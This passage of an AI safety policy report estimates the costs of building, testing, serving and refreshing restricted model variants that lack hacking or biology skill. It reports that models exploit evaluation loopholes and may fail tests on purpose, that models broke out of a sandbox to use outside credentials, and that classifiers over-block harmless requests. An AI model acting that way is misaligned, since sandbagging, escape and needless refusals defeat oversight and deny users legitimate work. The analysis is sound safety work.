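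Post-training is the largest gap, as it is for adapters, and Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning as an open problem. If the developer post-trains with the modules on, the shared weights may pick up dual-use skill from the modules' contributions. If it post-trains with them off, the unrestricted model may not be able to use its virology module in conversation. Reinforcement learning also requires the developer to decide which module to update when a coding task teaches something about security.

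A little evidence suggests that routing can work in reinforcement learning. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to move around a grid of 25 squares and routed what it learned about reaching a wanted square and an unwanted one into separate parts of the network. When they labelled the outcome of only 5% of episodes, steering the agent with the wanted part worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels. The approach could in principle send what a model learns from hacking tasks to a removable module, so that both variants could share one course of post-training, though a model that writes software is far more complex than this agent.

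The networks were also simpler and smaller than those frontier developers train. Kimi K3 has about 560 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a learned router picks different parts of the network for each token. SGTM and GRAM have been tried on networks without such a router, so a developer using a mixture-of-experts model would have to make its router work with the routing that SGTM or GRAM adds.

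Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a related method, NULLs, at about the same time as GRAM. According to Roland and colleagues, NULLs uses sparse masks to isolate many individual facts in one size of model, while GRAM isolates a few broad subjects across many sizes. Removing single facts is better suited to deleting someone's personal data on request than to making a restricted research model, which has to lack a whole field.

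Roland and colleagues say using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic, which took part in the research and would be the obvious first user, says that none of its commercial models use GRAM and that it doesn't know whether any will.

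## Testing and serving an extra model

Whatever method the developer uses, it has one more model to maintain. It must test what the variant can and can't do, follow the rules that apply to it, keep its weights loaded on chips that could be used for other work, and fix it when it breaks. The earlier example set aside $15 million for testing and $30 million for serving, but both figures were invented.

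### Which tests the variant needs

The developer needs evidence that the variant is weak in the restricted subject and still strong at everything else. To test for weakness, it can start with question sets such as WMDP, which are quick to run. Agent tests are slower because the model has to work toward a target using a computer and some tools, and testers count how often it succeeds. The testers should then repeat both kinds of test on a copy that has been through the relearning test.

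If the variant will have a search tool when deployed, testers should give it one too, since filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using text it finds. It isn't clear how much search would help on a long, realistic task. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers on the web better than novices do, so a model ignorant of virology might be bad at searching for it. They know of no direct test of this on a large model.

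Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a malicious user could, and to test the model with the tools it will have in use. For an in-house research agent, those tools might include the company's code, spare chips and permission to fine-tune other models, which is far more than standard benchmarks provide.

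Running an automated test suite once is cheap by a frontier company's standards. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates costs on GPT-4.5 and the much cheaper DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices. *EarlyEval* (2026) takes measured costs for three frontier models from a public leaderboard. Two test suites for agents estimate their own costs: *ResearchGym* (2026), which uses AI research problems, and *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests safety in everyday tasks.

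| Test suite | What the model does | Cost of one pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solves security puzzles | $197 on GPT-4.5, $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1 | *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* |
| GAIA, hardest level | Carries out multi-step assistant tasks | $1,265 on GPT-4.5, $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1 | *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* |
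| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | Several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs that involve images | Over $2,200 on the costliest model | *EarlyEval* |
| ResearchGym | Does AI research | Over $300 for the model, about $360 for chips | *ResearchGym* |
| Risky-Bench | Makes about 1,000 everyday agent runs | $50 to $500 | *Risky-Bench* |

Most of these are prices for outside customers, and a developer presumably pays less to run its own model. The top of the Risky-Bench range looks too low, because the paper lists $500 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but its own token counts and prices give about $1,050. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that newer agent benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive, but the warning concerns small academic groups. A hundred passes at $2,200 each would cost $220,000, or 0.04% of the cost of the $550 million variant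 in the earlier example.

Published totals also leave out most of the labour. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, includes the cost of the model and paid data look-ups but not infrastructure, storage or the analysts who review the results. Developers seldom publish the cost of their dangerous-capability testing. The nearest thing to a standard is the Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. It also calls for testers with a PhD, three years' experience or the equivalent, and for engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that could make a model seem weaker than it is.

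Suppose the company assigns five people to hacking tests and five to biology tests, and outside teams of the same size repeat the work. If each person works 20 days, the testing takes 400 person-days and costs $1 million at an assumed $2,500 a day. It could also delay the variant's first use by a month.

### Why absence costs more to show than presence

One working attack proves that a model can hack. Repeated failures can't prove that it never will, so the testers can only put a ceiling on its success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, the testers need

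$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Opus 5 ten attempts at its simulated company network, which was enough to show that the model usually succeeds. Ten failures would have ruled out only success rates above 26%. Rates near 1% do occur. Opus 4.7 produced a full Firefox exploit in 1.2% of attempts, and at that rate more than half of 50-attempt tests would produce no full exploit.

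At an assumed $5 per attempt, 3,000 attempts at each of 50 tasks cost $750,000. Developers already give models some extra chances. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts at a question in weapons tests. But a company that runs thousands of research agents a day has to worry about successes much rarer than five attempts can reveal.

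Spending limits can also hide successes. The tests in *Beyond Success Rate* stop a run when it reaches a fixed budget and count it as a failure. This probably matters little for comparing products, since most successful models finished well below the limit. However, a test meant to show that a model lacks a capability would miss a slow but successful attack, and an agent inside the company might have enough time to carry it out.

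Fine-tuning attacks are harder to test. Casper and colleagues say that testing them exhaustively would take too much compute, because an attacker can vary the learning rate, the number of steps, the algorithm and, most importantly, the training text. Defences that hold against some attacks fail against others. An attacker can also prune a model's weights, merge it with another model or store its weights at lower precision.

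A developer could afford a large but limited search over fine-tuning settings. At the earlier figure of $400 million for 16.5 trillion tokens, training a frontier model costs about $24 per million tokens. At that rate, the half-million-token relearning test used by Roland and colleagues would cost about $12, and the 305-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* about $7,400. Trying five learning rates, four mixes of text and three run lengths would take 60 runs and cost at most about $440,000 per subject. Five Cybench passes on each fine-tuned copy would add about $60,000 at the GPT-4.5 price.

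A low score on a dangerous-capability test can also be misleading. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This is a particular problem for a variant meant for alignment research. The company wants to restrict it partly in case it has hidden goals, and a model with hidden goals would have the most reason to fail a hacking test on purpose. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions is one of the better checks, because it trains the model to show what it can do.

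Labour, repeated attempts and fine-tuning for two subjects cost roughly $3.5 million, well below the $15 million in the earlier example. This assumes the company reuses the tests it built for its unrestricted model. Adding trials in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help could close much of that gap.

### How the rules treat a derived model

The EU's AI Act gives developers duties for each model they put on the market, so it matters whether a variant counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same developer makes from that run is still the same model. An unlearned copy, a late branch and a network with a module switched off would therefore all be versions of the unrestricted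 model.

A variant pretrained separately on filtered data would be a new model and need its own documentation and training-data summary. If its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the developer would also have to assess and reduce its "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. It is less clear whether a distilled model counts as new. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, but a student model trained from random weights on the whole corpus closely resembles one from a new pretraining run.

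The Code of Practice allows a simpler assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. For each risk, the new model must raise no materially different scenario for harm, score no more than negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, but it must justify the claim to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, qualifying models can also be exempt from the duty to publish summaries of their safety reports.

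A restricted variant should qualify easily on hacking and weapons. It may not qualify on loss of control or harmful manipulation, the other two risks that every signatory must assess, because the developer meant to keep most of the abilities involved. If the unrestricted model was acceptable only because classifiers screened its outputs, the developer also can't assume that a variant running without them is equally safe.

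The shortcut shows only that the variant is no more dangerous than the unrestricted model, which may be very good at hacking. A company that wants to give its research agents more freedom on the grounds that they can't hack still needs the expensive evidence.

Some in-house variants may fall outside these duties. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model used as a research assistant by a few staff probably doesn't meet either condition, but an agent that helps align the next commercial model might. A variant of a model already on sale is arguably covered because its parent is. In any case, signatories of the Code of Practice have to report how a model is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

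Different rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Unlearning would use far less than that. Distillation into a partly noised copy, at the weaker setting described earlier, could use more or less than a third.

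The rules also leave much to developers' own safety frameworks, which set out how each company tests and manages dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and say most such initiatives are still voluntary. Signatories of the Code of Practice choose their own trigger points for lighter tests, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development. The example framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, includes a section on similarly safe or safer models, so a framework need not require a full assessment of every variant. Anthropic nevertheless published detailed hacking results for its own lightly restricted models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

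### Keeping a second set of weights loaded

A company serving a model keeps the model's weights in its chips' memory. In the simplest design, the chips read all the weights to produce each new token. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so that one read of the weights produces the next token for every request in the batch.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights barely fit on eight chips, and a company might use 16 to leave room for users' text. At $2 per chip-hour, that server costs $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. If each pass through the model takes a fiftieth of a second and produces one token per request, a single request produces 180,000 tokens an hour at a cost of $178 per million. Sixty-four requests at once produce 11.5 million tokens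 an hour at about $2.80 per million, ignoring the small slowdown from larger batches.

A restricted variant with few users therefore wastes much of its hardware. In this example, a company runs its unrestricted model for customers on 2,000 of these servers, which are busy 60% of the time. A small research team needs half a server's full output on average, but two servers at its busiest, plus one spare. A large fleet of research agents needs 50 servers on average and 100 at its busiest, plus 10 spares. The table compares three ways to serve the variant by their extra cost per year, in millions of dollars, compared with serving the same requests on the customers' servers.

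| Arrangement | Small research team | Large fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate servers for the restricted variant | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Shared base with an adapter on every server | 14 | 14 |
| Shared base with an adapter on a small mixed pool | about 0.02 | about 0.2 |

The middle row is expensive because the shared base is the restricted model, so every customer request must pass through the adapter. An adapter that adds 2.5% to the arithmetic costs $14 million across the whole customer fleet, and a GRAM module with about 6% of the model's weights would cost about $34 million. Keeping idle servers for a few researchers costs much less than either.

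A mixed pool avoids both costs. On most servers, the company permanently merges the adapter into the base weights, which leaves the model at its original size. It keeps the adapter separate only on as many servers as the separate deployment would have used, and customers' requests fill the time researchers leave unused there. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work on serving many adapters from one base, and report that GRAM and adapters added at most 10% to the active weights in the MLP layers. They don't report serving speeds, so the savings above depend on the assumed figures.

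Two variants can share servers only if they have the same underlying weights. Filtered, unlearned and distilled variants, and any that went through separate post-training, therefore need their own. A shared pool also keeps the missing capability within reach of the restricted agent, so separate machines may be worth a few million dollars a year.

A developer can also reduce the hardware that a separate deployment wastes. Research agents can usually wait longer than customers, so the developer can queue their work for hours when the deployment would otherwise be idle. It can also unload the variant when nobody needs it, since reading 1,000 gigabytes back into memory at 10 gigabytes a second takes under two minutes. A distilled model a tenth the size would fit on a single chip and might cost less to run than sending the same work to the unrestricted model.

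Even the large fleet costs only a quarter of the $30 million in the earlier example, though it would cost more when chips are scarce.

### Engineering work for two models

Developers haven't described the staff needed to maintain a line of restricted models, so most of this work has to be inferred from how the restriction methods operate. Large companies already maintain several models at once, and a restricted variant could use the same release tools and monitoring. The additional work comes mainly from keeping the restriction in place.

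Training data is probably the hardest part. New material arrives constantly, including user conversations, synthetic text and solutions written by the unrestricted model, and any of it could teach the model the restricted subject. Someone has to label each new dataset and control which training jobs can read it. Including one wrong folder in a post-training run could restore the capability, and the team might not notice until the next tests.

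Engineers also adjust prompts and tools for each model, mostly by trial and error. Instructions written for the unrestricted model may rely on knowledge that the restricted model lacks, and the restricted model's search tool needs its own list of blocked sources. Engineers can fix a bug in shared software once, but correcting a model's behaviour can mean training both models and then retesting the restricted one.

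A second set of weights also adds security work. The security measures in the Code of Practice include keeping a secure register of every device that stores unreleased weights and reviewing who can access them at least every six months. The company also has to keep the unrestricted weights away from its own research agents, which ordinary access rules for staff may not cover.

Ten engineers could plausibly do all this. Assuming $1 million a year each in pay and overheads, they would cost $10 million a year, more than the estimated testing bill and the small team's servers combined. A company that only left hacking tasks out of post-training might need two or three engineers.

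## Keeping a restricted variant current across releases

The estimates so far cover one restricted variant of one unrestricted model. A developer that keeps the variant current incurs some of those costs again each time it replaces the unrestricted model, which frontier developers now do every few weeks. The table lists Anthropic's top models over just under a year, from the one in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) to the pair in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It leaves out the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models.

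| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, for selected partners |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

That makes ten releases in 350 days, or one every 39 days on average. A restricted variant that followed only the strongest class, Mythos, would have had to keep up with four, which Anthropic released two to three months apart from April to November.

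Epoch AI tracks which model in the industry scores highest on its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so the true median is probably somewhat longer.

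### New base models and updates to old ones

The work needed to refresh a restricted variant depends on whether the latest release has a new base model. If it does, matching it with filtered pretraining takes another full pretraining run. If the release is the old base with more post-training, the restricted variant can keep its old base too.

Among the large American developers, OpenAI's releases are the easiest to sort by base model. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 followed by 5 March 2026. DataNorth AI's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5* describes these updates as incremental refinements on the same base. The base changed with GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. DataNorth AI attributes that description to OpenAI. The GPT-5 series therefore stayed on the old base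 for eight and a half months.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has another new base. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Russian-language news site InfoCity, reports that it was the first model to train on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. Neither statement is conclusive, since reinforcement learning can also fill a large cluster. Version numbers aren't conclusive either. The title of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* suggests an update, but GPT-5.5 also looked like an update.

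If the run included pretraining, repeating it would have been expensive. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 100,000 chips cost $144 million a month.

Anthropic doesn't disclose which of its models share a base, but two details give some indication. Opus 4.7 has an updated tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the same text now produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A model learns its weights for a particular set of tokens, so a new tokenizer usually means new pretraining, although a developer can also adapt an old model with further training. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists June 2026 as Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by 9 June, so Fable 5.2 must have learned from newer text, through either new pretraining or an added stage of training on recent documents. A developer maintaining a filtered line would have to screen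 those documents as well.

### What each refresh has to redo

The table sets out the work for each method. After every refresh, the developer also has to repeat the tests.

| Method | After an update to the old base | After a new base | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining | Post-training | Pretraining and post-training | Filter and labelled examples |
| Late branching | Post-training of the restricted branch | The extra stage on withheld text, and post-training of the restricted branch | Filter and withheld text |
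| Hacking tasks last | Hacking tasks, on a copy | The same | Sorted list of tasks |
| Unlearning | Unlearning, including the search for settings | The same | Forget set, retain set and code |
| Distillation | Unlearning, a new student and its post-training | The same | Forget set, retain set and code |
| Removable modules | Post-training of the restricted variant | Routing during pretraining, and post-training | Labels and routing code |

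When a new release uses the same base model as the last one, methods that start from a filtered base may need little compute to update the restricted variant. If the unrestricted model was updated by further training the previous release, the developer can give the previous restricted variant the same extra training, minus any dangerous tasks. If the developer restarted post-training from the base, the restricted variant needs a full post-training run too.

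Filters are cheap to reuse. Scanning a trillion tokens of new text would cost about $10,000, based on the earlier estimate of $170,000 for 16.5 trillion tokens. But a filter goes out of date as its subject changes, and hacking changes much faster than virology. A classifier trained on last year's attack write-ups may miss a newly named technique, so someone has to keep adding new examples to the forget set.

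Developers increasingly have to screen text from their own models. InfoCity reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model trained with substantial help from earlier models. If those earlier models write training text, a restricted model line needs either its own models to generate that text or a second filter.

Developers can reuse test scripts across releases but have to run them again, because a model's behaviour can change a great deal in one update. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Results for Mythos 5 would have been a poor guide to a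 model released five months later. The 3.1% figure also calls for some caution, because Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did.

### Carrying a change from one version to the next

It would save a lot of work if a developer could make a restriction once and copy it to later models. After an unlearning run, the developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones:

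$$\delta = \theta_{\text{restricted}} - \theta_{\text{unrestricted}}$$

The developer adds $\delta$ to the weights of the next release. An adapter is a compressed version of $\delta$, and the developer can attach it to the new model instead of training another adapter. People who customise open-weight models routinely do this, for example by attaching an adapter trained on a base model to the same model's chat version.

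Whether the result works depends on how far the new model has moved. Take one layer with weights $W$, an adapter $BA$ and an input $x$. If an update changes the weights by $\Delta$, the layer computes

$$(W + \Delta + BA)\,x = Wx + \Delta x + BAx$$

The updated model still adds the adapter's contribution, $BAx$, but the update has also changed the earlier layers, so $x$ is no longer quite the input that the adapter learned to respond to. The mismatch is small after a small update but could be large after months of reinforcement learning, and the adapter might then suppress only part of the subject or interfere with something else.

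The method fails when the base model is new. A network's neurons have no natural order, so a developer could swap neurons 7 and 12 in a layer, along with all their connections, without changing the network's behavior. Separate pretraining runs produce different arrangements, so a change meant for neuron 7 in the old model would be applied to an unrelated neuron in the new one. If the new model is a different size, the developer can't add the changes at all. The number-sequence experiments by Tang and colleagues are consistent with this, since hidden preferences passed far less often to students built on a different base.

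Carrying an unlearning change forward to a new release would save little money even where it works, because twenty fresh runs cost about $670,000 by the earlier estimate and the developer has to test the result either way. The carried change could still be a useful starting point for a short extra run that repairs the mismatch with the new release.

Copying the post-training would save much more. If a restricted base and an unrestricted base differ only by a short late stage of training on withheld text, the developer could post-train the unrestricted one, calculate how its weights changed, and add that change to the restricted base. This would avoid a second post-training run, which cost $100 million in the earlier example, if it worked. But the change would include any hacking skill the model learned in post-training. The developer would have to leave out the hacking tasks until after measuring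 the change, then test the restricted model thoroughly for hacking skill learned from ordinary coding tasks.

Small changes that weaken a model on particular requests have already reached a commercial product. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to limit Fable 5 on certain AI-development requests through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Steering vectors are directions that a developer adds to a model's activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes methods such as adapters. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A steering vector is specific to one model, so Anthropic would have to find it again for a model with a new base.

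### Three refresh policies

A developer can choose among three policies for keeping the line current.

- **Refresh at every release.** The developer makes a new restricted variant for each new unrestricted model, including updates to an old base.
- **Refresh only with a new base model.** The restricted variant skips the updates in between.
- **Re-derive by unlearning.** The developer copies the latest unrestricted model, unlearns the dangerous subjects in the copy, and discards the previous variant.

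The policies differ in how far the restricted variant falls behind. Let $\tau$ be the time between releases of the unrestricted model, $R$ the time between refreshes, and $d$ the delay between an unrestricted release and the matching restricted variant. Measure the lag at any moment as the gap between the release date of the newest unrestricted model and that of the model the variant matches. If releases and refreshes come at regular intervals, the average lag is

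$$\bar{\ell} = d + \frac{R - \tau}{2}$$

For example, suppose a company releases a model every two months, changes its base every six, refreshes the restricted variant only when the base changes, and needs one month to finish each refresh. The variant matches the newest model for the first month after a refresh arrives. It is then two months behind for two months, four months behind for the next two, and six months behind for the last month before the next refresh. The average lag is $(0 + 4 + 8 + 6)/6 = 3$ months, which matches the formula's $1 + (6-2)/2 = 3$. If the company refreshes at every release, $R$ equals $\tau$ and the average lag is the one-month delay.

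Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. Its comparison of open and closed models implies a faster rate of 2 points a month, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At these rates, a model three months behind would score 3.5 to 6 points lower than the best one. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored nearly 9 points more than GPT-5.

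The four-month figure is also a practical limit on how far a restricted variant can trail the frontier. Beyond that, a company could download an open-weight model at least as capable for its alignment team, although that model would lack the restriction.

### A twelve-month example

The example below uses the earlier $400 million for pretraining and $100 million for post-training, and adds these assumptions:

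- The company releases six models a year, two months apart. Two have new bases, and the other four are updates that each add $50 million of post-training. Training the unrestricted line therefore costs $1.2 billion a year.
- Each refresh needs a month of testing at $3.5 million, the earlier estimate for two subjects.
- The company has enough chips to train the restricted variant alongside the unrestricted model. For most methods, testing is then the only delay, so $d$ is one month.
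- Unlearning can't begin until the unrestricted model is finished. It takes two weeks, which makes $d$ a month and a half.
- Distillation uses the partly noised copy at its weaker setting. Each student costs about $250 million, including its own post-training, and is ready after three months.
- Late branching costs $44 million in extra pretraining for each base, the top of the earlier range. Modules cost $25 million, including the compute needed to make up their loss of general ability.
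- With hacking tasks last, the company runs those tasks on a copy of each release at $15 million a time, including rehearsal. It would otherwise have spent $5 million on them once per base.

Costs are in millions of dollars and cover one year. They leave out engineers and serving, which vary less between the methods.

| Method | Policy | Extra training | Tests | Total | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
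| Filtered pretraining | Every release | 1,200 | 21 | 1,221 | 1 month |
| Filtered pretraining | New base only | 1,000 | 7 | 1,007 | 3 months |
| Late branching | Every release | 488 | 21 | 509 | 1 month |
| Late branching | New base only | 288 | 7 | 295 | 3 months |
| Removable modules | Every release | 450 | 21 | 471 | 1 month |
| Removable modules | New base only | 250 | 7 | 257 | 3 months |
| Hacking tasks last | Every release | 80 | 21 | 101 | 1 month |
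| Hacking tasks last | New base only | 20 | 7 | 27 | 3 months |
| Distillation | Every release | 1,500 | 21 | 1,521 | 3 months |
| Distillation | New base only | 500 | 7 | 507 | 5 months |
| Unlearning | Re-derive every release | 4 | 21 | 25 | 1.5 months |

A company that has paid for a filtered base gains little by skipping the updates, which saves $214 million, or 18% of the total, but triples its lag. With late branching, the same $214 million is 42% of the total, so skipping is easier to justify. These results assume that each update costs $50 million. If reinforcement learning raised that to $200 million, keeping a filtered line current would cost about $1.8 billion a year, and skipping the updates would save nearly half of it.

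Distillation works poorly with frequent releases. Each student takes three months and a new teacher comes out every two, so the variant is always at least one release behind. A company could instead start from the previous student, which already lacks the dangerous subject, and train it on the new teacher's outputs. The student would need to learn only what changed between the two teachers, which should take less compute.

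For unlearning, the tests cost five times as much as the training. A company can update an unlearned variant with every release for about 2% of what a filtered line costs, but the restriction is weaker because the missing capability returns more easily than in the other variants.

If a developer has only one cluster large enough for pretraining, and pretraining takes three months, a filtered variant would fall up to three more months behind with each new base model.

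Updating a restricted variant soon after each release isn't always worth the compute and engineering time. A research project may last longer than two months, and a team that changes models halfway through can't easily tell whether a new result comes from its own idea or from the new model. Some teams would probably skip updates even if updating took no extra compute or work.

### Restricted and open lines in practice

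According to The Indian Express, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, while preserving its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

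The filtering had only a modest effect. It roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passes about four-fifths of the test. K3.1 Pro also outscored its predecessor, so one generation of general progress outweighed the filtering, as it outweighed the missing cyber training in Claude Opus. A developer that applies the same filter to every release may not be able to keep successive models weak at hacking.

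Anthropic's choice of fallback models suggests that it has faced the problem of keeping a restricted model current. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers it instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) named Opus 4.8 as that model in June. By November, Help Net Security reports, Opus 5 was answering the blocked biology requests, but Opus 4.8 was still answering the ones about hacking. Anthropic could have upgraded both, but it may have kept Opus 4.8 for hacking because Opus 5 is much better at building exploits. If so, Anthropic had a safety reason not to replace a restricted model that was more than five months old.

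Developers can keep a restricted variant current with less training by using a smaller model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (30 June 2026) describes a mid-sized model that performs close to Opus 4.8, released a month earlier, but has a "much lower ability to perform cybersecurity tasks" than the Opus models of the time. Like Opus 5, Sonnet 5 could have served as the restricted model without an additional training run. But the next Sonnet may not be as weak at hacking, because that weakness isn't why Anthropic makes the model.

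Open-weight models that a company maintains alongside its closed ones are a rough comparison for restricted variants. They aren't restricted in the sense used here, but they compete with the main product for the same chips and engineers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, the open model scores 140.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 the following April, eight and a half months later, which left the unchanged open model 18 points behind, about twice the original gap.

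Companies whose main product is an open model update it much more often. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2 Thinking in November, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K2.7 Code in June. A restricted line has no customers demanding that pace unless the company also sells it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells a restricted and a less restricted product at the top of its range without training two models, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has strict classifiers for hacking and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic began this arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and kept it for versions 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026) and 5.2.

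A classifier doesn't depend on the weights of the model it guards, so a developer can put the old classifier in front of a new model on the first day, without waiting for a second training run. The developer still has to check that the classifier works with the new model, because a more capable model may need stricter rules or may phrase dangerous answers in new ways.

Customers bear the burden when the classifier blocks harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In biology, the safeguards blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company chose to release the model on time and accept many wrong blocks.

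*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users found harmless requests triggered the safeguards, and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

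On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. Over several weeks it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught dangerous and dual-use requests. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. After the change, questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework mostly got through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

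The update arrived 59 days after the launch, and Fable 5.1 replaced the model 25 days later. The model therefore spent about 70% of its time as the newest Fable with a biology classifier that Anthropic knew was too broad. Classifiers let users of a restricted product have a new model immediately instead of waiting for a separate restricted variant, but the model refuses too much until the developer fixes the classifiers.

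The blocks continued to fall in later releases.

| Change | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, update of 7 August | – | about 85% fewer fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, September | 60% fewer false positives | – |
| Fable 5.2, November | about 60% fewer blocks | about 40% fewer blocks |

The figures aren't quite comparable, because some count all blocks and others only mistaken ones, but taken at face value, hacking blocks would have fallen to about a sixth of their original level and biology blocks to about a tenth. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also attributes part of the September improvement to a policy change that allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits, so that part of the drop didn't come from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic hasn't published the number of blocked requests, so these percentages can't be turned into a cost in dollars.

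A rough guess at the update's engineering cost is $3.3 million, assuming twenty people worked on the classifier for two months at the earlier figure of $1 million a year each. That is about what it costs to test one restricted variant. A developer that already runs classifiers for its customers could use the same ones on its research agents at almost no extra cost.

Mistaken blocks by a classifier would hurt research agents more than they hurt most customers, because agents work on long tasks. If a classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly interrupting an agent in each hour of work, an eight-hour task has an 8% chance of at least one interruption, and a 48-hour task has a 38% chance. After each interruption, a weaker model takes over part of the work, or the work stops. An agent debugging low-level code all day would also trigger a hacking classifier more often than an ordinary user does.

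The silent limits on AI-development requests may lead a researcher to conclude that an idea doesn't work, because the researcher doesn't know the answer was deliberately weakened. After a visible refusal, the researcher could rephrase the question or use another model. A company would have to switch the silent limits off for its own alignment team.
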